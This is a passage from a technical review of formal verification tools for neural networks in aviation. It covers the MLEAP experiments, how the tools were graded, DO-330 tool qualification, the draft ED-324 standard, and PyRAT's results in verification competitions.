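| Reachability | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Scalability | Needs human work | Through sampling | Locally |

An estimate from sampled inputs and a proof both count as "suitable" for the stability of a trained network, although a proof is stronger evidence. "Locally" in the last row means that a proof usually covers only the neighbourhood of one input, though the consortium makes an exception for some networks with few inputs.

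It therefore recommends combining the methods, and finds that most formal tools are still academic, with a few industrial ones emerging. The table is labelled an "a priori assessment", so it records what the consortium expected based on the literature rather than experimental results.

### Craters in space images

The most informative formal verification experiment used a small network that determines whether an image contains a crater, for use in a spacecraft's landing system. The MLEAP Consortium trained it on about 1,000 grey-scale, 32-by-32-pixel images from the Rosetta mission. The team verified the network with ERAN, an academic tool from ETH Zurich, which it had to modify significantly to represent the disturbances it wanted to study.

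The team first let every pixel vary at once and tried two kinds of set, zonotopes and the more precise polytopes, on 1,312 validation images.

| Set | Proved stable, each pixel ±1 | Proved stable, each pixel ±2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 1,129 (86%) | 72 (5%) |
| Polytopes | 1,212 (92%) | 157 (12%) |

Nobody could see a change of one or two grey levels out of 256, yet at ±2 the proofs almost disappear.

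Some of the failures must come from the verifier, because polytopes proved more than twice as many images stable as zonotopes did for the same network. The remaining 1,155 images could be unstable or merely unproved. The closing slides include this question and leave a comparison with adversarial attacks for future work. In Airbus' stress study, attacks quickly settled the same question for many of the points.

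The team then modelled two realistic camera defects. Gamma radiation leaves thin straight lines on an image, and reflections in the lens leave a grey disc with a brighter rim, called a halo. In both models, only the pixels inside the lines or halo can change, by up to a chosen number of grey levels.

| Disturbance | Largest change | Class 1 stable | Class 2 stable | All images stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
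| Radiation | 15 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Radiation | 95 | 96.7% | 80.3% | 90.1% |
| Radiation | 175 | 87.6% | 48.4% | 71.9% |
| Radiation | 255 | 67.5% | 24.6% | 50.3% |
| Halo | 1 | 97.4% | 63.0% | 83.6% |
| Halo | 5 | 87.0% | 19.3% | 59.9% |
| Halo | 10 | 45.4% | 15.4% | 33.4% |

These proofs are more useful to an engineer than the ones about all pixels. For half the images, a radiation line can take any brightness from black to white without changing the decision. The halo results are weaker, probably because a halo can cover up to half the image, while a thin line covers less than a tenth. A halo that changes pixels by 10 grey levels is also faint.

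The MLEAP Consortium's operating conditions for this system allow any number of radiation marks anywhere in the image, but each proof covers only the pixels selected for the mark, so a mark elsewhere needs another proof. The conditions also describe tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, although the network takes 32 by 32. If the system shrinks the tiles, a mark two pixels wide on the camera will look different in the network's input.

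The practical finding is the difference between the classes, which the consortium takes as a sign that the network was poorly trained on one of them. Average accuracy had not revealed this. The report numbers the classes inconsistently, so it isn't clear which one is "crater". The experiment also doesn't set a minimum share of images that must be stable. Under LM-02, an applicant would have to choose that minimum and justify it.

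### Where the consortium used Saimple

Numalis' tool, Saimple, analysed three networks: a car and pedestrian detector, a heart rhythm classifier, and an aircraft damage detector. Saimple's support for detectors, which two of the three experiments relied on, was still in beta when the final report appeared.

The car and pedestrian detector was a small version of YOLOv3, a design that draws boxes around objects and labels them. It used colour images of 640 by 640 pixels, and the disturbance covered 1 to 15 percent of the image. The MLEAP Consortium chose where to put the disturbance by first perturbing the whole image and using Saimple's relevance results to see which areas influenced a given box. Analysing one image took 15 to 75 minutes.

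A detector computes many more boxes than it displays, and Saimple calculated stability and relevance for all of them, which produced files of several hundred gigabytes. A relevance mask for one box needs a value for each of about 1.2 million inputs. The consortium concluded that users have to filter out boxes that the detector would discard anyway. It doesn't report how many boxes were stable, so the experiment shows that the analysis can finish but not what an assessor could learn from it about the detector.

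The heartbeat classifier sorts recordings into five classes. The team ran Saimple over the whole dataset with two levels of disturbance. At the higher level, Saimple found more than two thirds of the recordings in class 3 unstable. Ordinary testing had already shown that the network was weak on this class, recognising only 78 to 80 percent of its recordings and assigning 11 percent to class 0.

The team looked at the unstable recordings and found that several had the wrong label. Some lacked features that a heartbeat of the labelled type should have. This is an attractive use for a verifier because an expert can check a wrongly flagged recording in a minute, and no safety claim depends on Saimple's answer. The closing slides recommend the procedure as good practice, but neither they nor the report gives the number of wrong labels found or indicates whether a simpler check, such as looking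 at the network's least confident answers, would have found them too.

Some of the recordings counted as unstable may simply not have been proved stable. The MLEAP Consortium describes abstract interpretation as comparing the classes' score ranges. If Saimple works this way, it has the weakness shown in the earlier two-pixel example.

### Damage on an aircraft's skin

The visual-inspection case is closer to what an aviation company would submit. Airbus wants a detector with a target accuracy of 95 percent to help maintenance staff find dents and lightning-strike damage in photographs of an aircraft. The network is a YOLOv5 with more than 21 million parameters, roughly 270 times as many as Airbus's stress network.

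The network's activation function, SiLU, is a smooth curve that takes a lot of computation to approximate. The MLEAP Consortium could analyse SiLU but replaced it with LeakyReLU, which consists of two straight lines, to save time on the project's server. The team then retrained the network, which took four days on a public dataset and a few minutes on Airbus' images. The retrained network performed very differently on the two damage classes, labelled dent_al and dent_lb.

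| Version | Average precision, dent_al | Average precision, dent_lb |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with SiLU | 52.1% | 66.9% |
| Analysed by Saimple, with LeakyReLU | 80.1% | 14.6% |

The consortium advises using the new version mainly for dent_al. A proof about the new version does not apply to the original, so an applicant who made the same change would have to use the LeakyReLU version in the product or start again. The choice of verifier can therefore influence the network's design, sometimes for the worse.

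Saimple analysed 48 random test images containing 105 boxes, 61 of which the network classified correctly. The disturbance covered each box and a margin around it. When each pixel could change by about one level, every box that the network had already drawn remained stable. Each validation took around 30 minutes. If that is the time for one image, 10,000 images would take about seven months on the same server.

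The closing slides show the calculated ranges for three boxes. "Confidence" is the score for the class, and "objectness" is the score for whether the box contains an object.

| Box | Confidence | Objectness |
|---|---|---|
| Dent_al | 0.99727 to 0.99728 | 0.9296 to 0.9297 |
| Lebdar | 0.99739 to 0.99739 | 0.7836 to 0.7837 |
| Dent_al | 0.99462 to 0.99468 | 0.4477 to 0.4616 |

The objectness of the third box varies more than a hundred times as much as that of the other two. If the detector displayed only boxes that score above 0.45, this one could appear or vanish because of a change nobody could see. The consortium also found that low-scoring boxes were generally more likely to become unstable. A maintenance organisation could use this to send doubtful boxes to a human inspector.

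The proofs don't address the most dangerous error, which is failing to detect a dent. They cover only disturbances around existing boxes, so they leave out images with no box around the dent. Wrongly classified boxes also passed, because the definition of stability doesn't require the classification to be correct.

The consortium used statistical tests for larger disturbances, measuring the original SiLU version's performance on images with blur and changes in brightness. Detection of dent_al dropped sharply, and detection of dent_lb somewhat less. Saimple's proofs concern a different version of the network, so the two sets of results can't be combined as evidence about either version. They still suggest that blur from an unsteady camera is a bigger threat to this kind of detector than a change of one pixel level.

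### ACAS Xu and the third aviation case

For the ACAS Xu networks, the MLEAP Consortium used nnenum, an academic verifier that gives exact answers for ReLU networks. Its developer, Stanley Bak, was also one of the two researchers who found the compressed prototype unsafe. The consortium was interested in reachability, which follows the network and its surroundings over many steps. An engineer defines the starting states, the forbidden states and a model of how each piece of advice changes the encounter. The network passes if no sequence of steps leads from a starting state to a forbidden one. This addresses the weakness of the hybrid design's proofs, which cover one decision at a time, but the result depends on how accurately the model describes the aircraft's movement.

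ACAS Xu also allowed a fair comparison between formal verification and a statistical guarantee called a generalisation bound. This bound limits, with high probability, the gap between a network's average error on its training data and its average error over the whole domain. For ACAS Xu, four formulas applied after training gave bounds from 0.008 to 0.1, which are tight enough to be useful. The networks are small, and each one learned from more than 13 million table entries. For the dent detector, the same formulas gave bounds from 15 to 4,642. The consortium calls such bounds vacuous and estimates that tight ones would require more than a billion training examples.

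Even the tight bounds limit only the average error. The consortium notes that two pieces of advice often have almost equal costs, so a small error can change which one the system gives. It says an error of 0.2 percent is enough when the costs differ by 1 percent, though simple arithmetic suggests it would take 0.5 percent on each. A verifier can determine, for each region of inputs, whether the error could change the advice.

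A plot of one network's advice shows a fault that averages hide. The plot covers two drones at the same height, flying in opposite directions at 430 feet per second. For some intruders far to the right, the network's output was a sharp turn, whereas the original table gives a weak left turn. The consortium noticed this by eye and left the cause for further analysis. A verifier that compared the network with the table box by box, as Damour and colleagues did, would have found every such region without anyone choosing the right plot.

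The last aviation case, a system that turns air traffic controllers' speech into text, shows a limit of formal methods. The consortium notes that most verifiers can't easily handle language models because nobody has properly defined local robustness for them. Specifying that a pixel may change by one level is much easier than specifying every recording in which a controller says the same sentence with a different accent. According to the closing slides, tests with altered speaking speed were insufficient and a more empirical approach is needed.

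### How far to trust the tool ratings

The MLEAP Consortium also graded ten tools, with two pluses as the highest mark. These are its grades for five of them on the properties that matter most here:

| Tool | Stability, trained network | Stability, converted network | Relevance | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saimple | ++ | ++ | ++ | + |
| PyRAT | ++ | + | N/A | + |
| ERAN | ++ | + | N/A | + |
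| α,β-CROWN | ++ | + | N/A | + |
| nnenum | N/A | N/A | N/A | ++ |

Saimple has the most top marks of the ten tools in the review. The review also includes PyRAT, but the consortium did not select it for the experiments. DECOMON isn't on the list, even though an Airbus subsidiary led the project.

The consortium graded the tools on their methods, their documentation and "our general knowledge of the tool", without running them against each other. The experiments above don't compare the tools either, because each network was tested with only one verifier. The consortium also writes that Saimple and PyRAT scale best, to networks with tens of millions of parameters, but it gives no running times for competing tools. Saimple did not enter the 2025 verification competition, where the organisers could have timed it against other tools on the same problems.

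Some individual grades are hard to defend. The consortium marks nnenum as not applicable to the stability of a trained network, yet it also describes nnenum as verifying convolutional ReLU networks, and the closing slides list the reachability experiment as a test of stability under LM-12. No experiment supports Saimple's advantage on converted networks, since its three case studies used trained networks, not versions converted for an aircraft's hardware.

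Saimple scored best on relevance, a category taken from the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Numalis, which makes Saimple, edits that series and so helped write the criteria. EASA's Concept Paper has no direct equivalent to relevance and uses the term explainability instead. Saimple assesses relevance with an "abstract gradient" that Numalis developed with the European Space Agency and had not published when the report came out, so outsiders couldn't examine the method. Numalis also presented this part of the project at the closing event. None of this makes the grades wrong, but it gives buyers reason not to treat them as an independent evaluation.

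The consortium's report discloses that Numalis is Saimple's developer. The other two members contributed what Numalis could not have supplied alone. Airbus provided real networks and data, and LNE is a public testing laboratory that has evaluated more than 950 AI systems. The report also includes less flattering results, such as the collapse of the crater proofs at ±2 and the files of several hundred gigabytes.

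The Rosetta images, the heartbeat recordings and the dataset for the car and pedestrian detector are all open, so another team could train similar networks and run PyRAT or α,β-CROWN on them. For the aircraft images, the consortium removed confidential details from the public version, but EASA arranged its own access to the models and data, so it can check those results even though competitors and academics can't.

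The report carries a disclaimer that it expresses the contractors' opinion and that nobody should rely on it as a commitment by EASA. EASA did, however, use preliminary results from the project's interim report in Issue 2 of the Concept Paper. An applicant can reasonably use MLEAP's methods, such as modelling a camera defect and measuring how strong it can get before the proofs fail, but it would be a mistake to cite the project as evidence that EASA accepts Saimple or any other verifier.

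## What tool qualification requires and what each tool offers

Aviation authorities use tool qualification to decide whether to rely on a verifier. The main standard is DO-330, which RTCA and EUROCAE published jointly in 2011. An applicant needs to qualify a tool only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output by other means. Using PyRAT's proofs in place of tests would require qualification, but using Saimple to find mislabelled heartbeat recordings would not, because an expert looks at every recording it flags.

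### How an error in the tool sets the level

There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on what an error in the tool could cause and on how critical the software is. Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect is minor. DO-178C combines the two as follows:

| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
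|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a fault into the product | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a fault, when the result also justifies dropping other activities | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss a fault, when the result replaces only the activity the tool automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A verifier usually belongs in the lower two rows, because it analyses a network without changing it. Suppose Airbus used DECOMON's proofs instead of testing random inputs around each stress prediction, as its engineers used to do. If DECOMON wrongly declared a point stable, it would miss a fault but not create one, so the last row would apply. If Airbus also used the proofs to justify skipping a separate check on the predictions, the middle row would apply.

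The hybrid ACAS Xu design may face a stricter requirement because its check module uses the network only in boxes that a verifier has proved, which makes the list of verdicts part of the airborne software. A false proof would put a fault into that software, so an authority could reasonably apply the top row, which means TQL-3 at level C. The team could lower that requirement by having an independent tool recheck the list.

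At TQL-5, the applicant writes down what the tool must do and tests whether it does, and nobody has to read the source code. TQL-4 adds evidence of how the developer specified and tested the tool, and TQL-3 also covers its design and code. CEA and Numalis could therefore support a TQL-5 qualification while keeping their source code closed, but for TQL-3 they would have to give somebody access to their development records.

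### What the dossier contains

The main items are easier to understand with a particular use in mind. For PyRAT on the int8 collision-avoidance networks, a dossier could look like this:

| Item | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Operational requirements | PyRAT returns "true" for a box only if the network gives acceptable advice at every point in it. The requirements list the permitted layers, number formats and settings. |
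| Known limits | No GPU and no hybrid zonotopes. A proof does not cover rounding in the product. |
| Requirement-based tests | Networks with known answers for every permitted layer, including a Cast near a rounding threshold, and properties that fail by a tiny margin. |
| Controlled version and environment | The exact version of PyRAT, Python and NumPy, the processor and all settings. |
| Problem record | Every known fault, the versions it affects and what users must do about it. |

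Tests like these check the places where errors are likely. The small network from the first section outputs exactly 1 at x = 1, so PyRAT should never prove that the network's output stays below 0.999999. A test with overlapping pooling windows would have caught the bug that led α,β-CROWN to report false proofs.

DO-333, the formal methods supplement, also requires the method's notation to have a precise mathematical meaning. The applicant must justify every assumption and show why the method never reports a property as true when it may be false. Lemesle and colleagues' paper supplies much of this soundness argument for PyRAT. Published work on CROWN supplies much of it for DECOMON's formulas, but doesn't cover DECOMON's rounding. Numalis could give a certification authority its argument for Saimple in confidence.

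The demand for precise notation is hard to meet. Ladner and colleagues report that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted subtly different files. Version 2.0 fixes this for properties, but the gap in ONNX remains.

DO-333 was also written for conventional software, so an applicant has to argue that its requirements suit a trained network. A justified method can still be implemented incorrectly, as with the α,β-CROWN bug, so the applicant needs DO-330's tests as well as DO-333's argument.

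### The unfinished standard for machine learning

ED-324/ARP6983 should settle some of these questions, but its publication date has slipped. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments on draft 7 from 1 August to mid-September. At that point, SAE and EUROCAE planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026.

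ED-324 was not published in June. In its annual report for 2025, EUROCAE (2026) lists it among almost 150 standards under development. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Two companion documents, one with supporting information and one with use cases, have a target of June 2027. Applicants may need to wait for those to see how the committee expects them to apply the standard.

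The first issue covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also goes no higher than level C, so an applicant can't use it for a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. If DO-178C's table carried over unchanged, every verifier that could miss faults but not introduce them would need only TQL-5. This would help all three makers, since TQL-5 is the level a user can reach mostly by testing the tool from outside.

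But the public slides on draft 7 set out no requirements for tools. They leave conventional software under DO-178C and its supplements, and describe the new standard as filling a gap without disrupting the existing system-level standards. Using DO-330 for verifiers too would fit that approach, though the slides don't confirm this. EASA's rules are also unfinished, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes the regulator as moving toward requirements for specific domains. A maker that wrote a complete dossier now would have to guess some of what authorities will require.

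### What the makers provide

The next table compares what a potential user can learn about each tool. "Undisclosed" means Numalis' brochure, product page and slides omit the item. "Ask" marks material that is missing from papers and brochures but that the maker may well give its customers.

| | PyRAT | DECOMON | Saimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and licence | Closed source; CEA licence, free for academic research | Public source; MIT licence | Commercial product |
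| Stated soundness | Sound for real arithmetic, in sound mode on a CPU | Upper and lower bounds; no statement about rounding | "Guaranteed" classifications; arithmetic undisclosed |
| Properties | Conditions on outputs over a box of inputs; comparisons between networks | Output bounds over boxes, balls and polytopes | Stability, sensitivity, relevance, reachability |
| Arithmetic | Floating point, with outward rounding on a CPU only | Floating point of the Keras backend; no documented rounding control | Undisclosed |
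| User documentation | Published paper; ask CEA for a manual | Public reference pages and tutorials | Public brochure and slides; ask Numalis for a manual |
| Published tests | Competition results; ask CEA for a test suite | Public test suite | MLEAP experiments; ask Numalis for a test suite |
| Release history | Exact versions for the 2025 and 2026 competitions; ask CEA for the rest | Four numbered releases | Ask Numalis |
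| Third-party software | Python, NumPy, PyTorch; a solver for hybrid zonotopes | Python, Keras 3 and a backend such as TensorFlow or PyTorch | Ask Numalis |

DECOMON is the easiest of the three to inspect. According to its release notes on Ecosyste.ms, the developers extended the test suite to Windows and macOS, began measuring test coverage, and added automatic checks of the documentation's code examples before the first numbered release. The notes also list individual fixes, such as those to the backward bounds for batch normalisation and to user-tuned bounds for softplus. An applicant could start a problem record from these, although the notes leave unclear whether the faults ever produced wrong bounds.

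According to one entry, the developers relaxed the precision that some tests require. This is normal for software that has to run on several platforms, but it matters to an assessor because a test with a tolerance can't detect a bound that is wrong by less than that tolerance. The suite may be good at catching mistakes in formulas and still miss the rounding errors that Jia and Rinard exploited.

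DECOMON's tests also cover only what its developers chose to check, while a qualification dossier needs tests of the user's own requirements. The user can write those tests and read the code when one fails. With PyRAT or Saimple, the user can write the same tests but depends on the maker to explain a failure. In return, the user can hold an institution to a support contract, which DECOMON's MIT licence does not provide.

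All three makers could learn from MathWorks, which sells a qualification kit for several of its development and verification tools. The kit contains template documents and test cases that customers run in their own environment. MathWorks also offers a verification library for its Deep Learning Toolbox, but a customer would need to check whether a kit covers it. A kit is an obvious way for makers of closed-source verifiers to supply most of a TQL-5 dossier once and let each customer complete it.

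### PyRAT's competition record

PyRAT is the only one of the three with a competition record. CEA-List reports that it came third in 2023 and second in 2024, and presents the second place as validation that the tool is effective. It came third again in the next two years. These are its results in the main track:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 3rd of 7 | 3rd of 13 |
| Score | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
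| Winner's score | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Properties proved | 1,074 | 1,586 |
| Counterexamples found | 1,018 | 1,093 |
| Results marked incorrect | 0, or 2 with a small tolerance | 0 |
| Machine | 64 virtual processors, no GPU | 32 virtual processors and a GPU |

Its score relative to the winner's barely changed, at 78 percent in 2025 and 77 percent in 2026.

PyRAT's two disputed results in 2025 were both proofs. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, the number of properties PyRAT had proved fell from 1,074 to 1,072, while its number of counterexamples stayed the same. Another tool had presumably found inputs that violated those two properties only within the tolerance. PyRAT may well have been right in real arithmetic, but the properties held by such a small margin that running the network on a different machine could produce a violation.

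In 2026 the organisers changed the rule. A counterexample that works only with a tolerance still earns points, but no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof. This is fairer, since the tolerance changes the property, but the clean result in 2026 covers fewer borderline cases than the stricter reading of 2025 did.

It isn't clear how many of PyRAT's proofs came from its sound mode. The 2025 machine had no GPU, so the team could have used the sound mode on every problem, but it didn't say whether it did when describing its entry. In 2026 the team chose a machine with a GPU. PyRAT probably ran on the GPU for at least the larger networks, and the sound mode doesn't work there. CEA had to submit the scripts that ran PyRAT on each problem, so it could answer the question by publishing the settings.

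### Why a high rank is not enough

The competition's scoring rewards a tool for deciding as many properties as possible. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one, so answering raises its expected score as long as the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 16. An aircraft programme could never accept such an error rate, although the penalty is severe for a competition. In 2026 NeuralSAT came fourth even though the organisers marked 94 of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

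Speed still affects the score, although the organisers no longer award a bonus for it. Each instance has a time limit, which was 20 seconds for the 1,080 properties of a sentence classifier, and a proof completed after the limit earns no points. Each benchmark contributes up to 100 points regardless of its size, so a team gains more from supporting another kind of network than from documenting the ones it already supports. An engineer who needs one small network verified may not care about speed or support for other kinds of network.

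Teams can also tune their tools for each benchmark. According to its 2025 description, PyRAT selects different modes and sets of values depending on the benchmark. The final score therefore combines results from many configurations, while a dossier would have to cover the one the applicant intends to use.

Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and call it "vibe-coded", meaning that the AI wrote the program from their instructions. It outscored PyRAT, which CEA has developed since 2019, and had no results marked incorrect. The scoring did not depend on whether anyone had written requirements for the tool, reviewed its code or recorded its faults. An applicant could in principle qualify an AI-written verifier at TQL-5, because that level concerns how the tool behaves, not who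 wrote it, but Vibecheck's second place would save very little of the qualification work.

The absence of wrong verdicts is better evidence than the rank. But the organisers mostly rely on other tools to expose false proofs, so a false proof could go unnoticed on the kind of problem that SoundnessBench contains. Both years' reports describe using known answers as an idea still to explore.

Even if the organisers had caught every false proof, zero errors in 1,586 proofs would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with an error rate of up to about 0.19 percent. At that rate, a verifier that proved all 304,000 boxes of the first hybrid ACAS Xu study could be wrong about roughly 575 of them. The real rate is probably much lower on such small networks, but a competition isn't large enough to show that. An applicant would do better to test the few operations in those networks thoroughly.

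The entry closest to DECOMON was SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, then CROWN, then a version of CROWN with tuned slopes. It proved 544 properties in 2026, about a third as many as PyRAT. SuperSimple uses auto_LiRPA rather than DECOMON's code, so this result indicates only how many properties the method they share can prove without splitting. For many of the remaining properties, Airbus would need an exact solver or another splitting method, as it did in the stress study.

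### Credit in approvals and experience from projects

None of the published projects with PyRAT, DECOMON or Saimple reports that an authority qualified the tool or accepted its proofs as evidence for an approval. CEA-List's account of PyRAT's industrial users mentions no qualification, and Airbus presents certification only as a hope for DECOMON. A qualification may still exist, since applicants and authorities rarely publish such files, but a maker would have good reason to advertise one.

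PyRAT's developers argue that use in real projects builds confidence in the tool. Lemesle and colleagues describe it as "time-tested" in national and international projects and with industrial partners, and CEA-List points out that companies already use it. The argument has some merit, because industrial networks contain layers and number formats that academic benchmarks lack. Work with Airbus, for example, led CEA to add support for int8 arithmetic. Each project also gives the developers a chance to find faults that their own tests missed.

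An authority qualifies a tool for a stated use, in a stated version and environment, as part of a particular approval. PyRAT's success on mooring lines doesn't show that it handles the Cast operations in a quantised collision-avoidance network. Success with an older version doesn't cover a newer one either, unless somebody has analysed the changes. Those changes can be large. DECOMON's move to Keras 3, for example, replaced the library on which all its calculations depend.

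DO-330 allows applicants to use a tool's service history or reuse an earlier qualification, but both require records showing which version was used, for what purpose, how similar that use was to the planned use, and how problems were reported and resolved. A list of customers doesn't contain this information. A project that kept such records from the start could produce useful evidence even if it never led to an approval.

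Airbus may already have some test evidence for DECOMON. In the stress study, the team also ran its exact solver alone on every point that DECOMON had proved stable. Comparing the verdicts point by point would test DECOMON against a separate method on an industrial problem. A report of the comparison would have to include the versions of DECOMON, Keras and the solver, and any disagreement and its cause.
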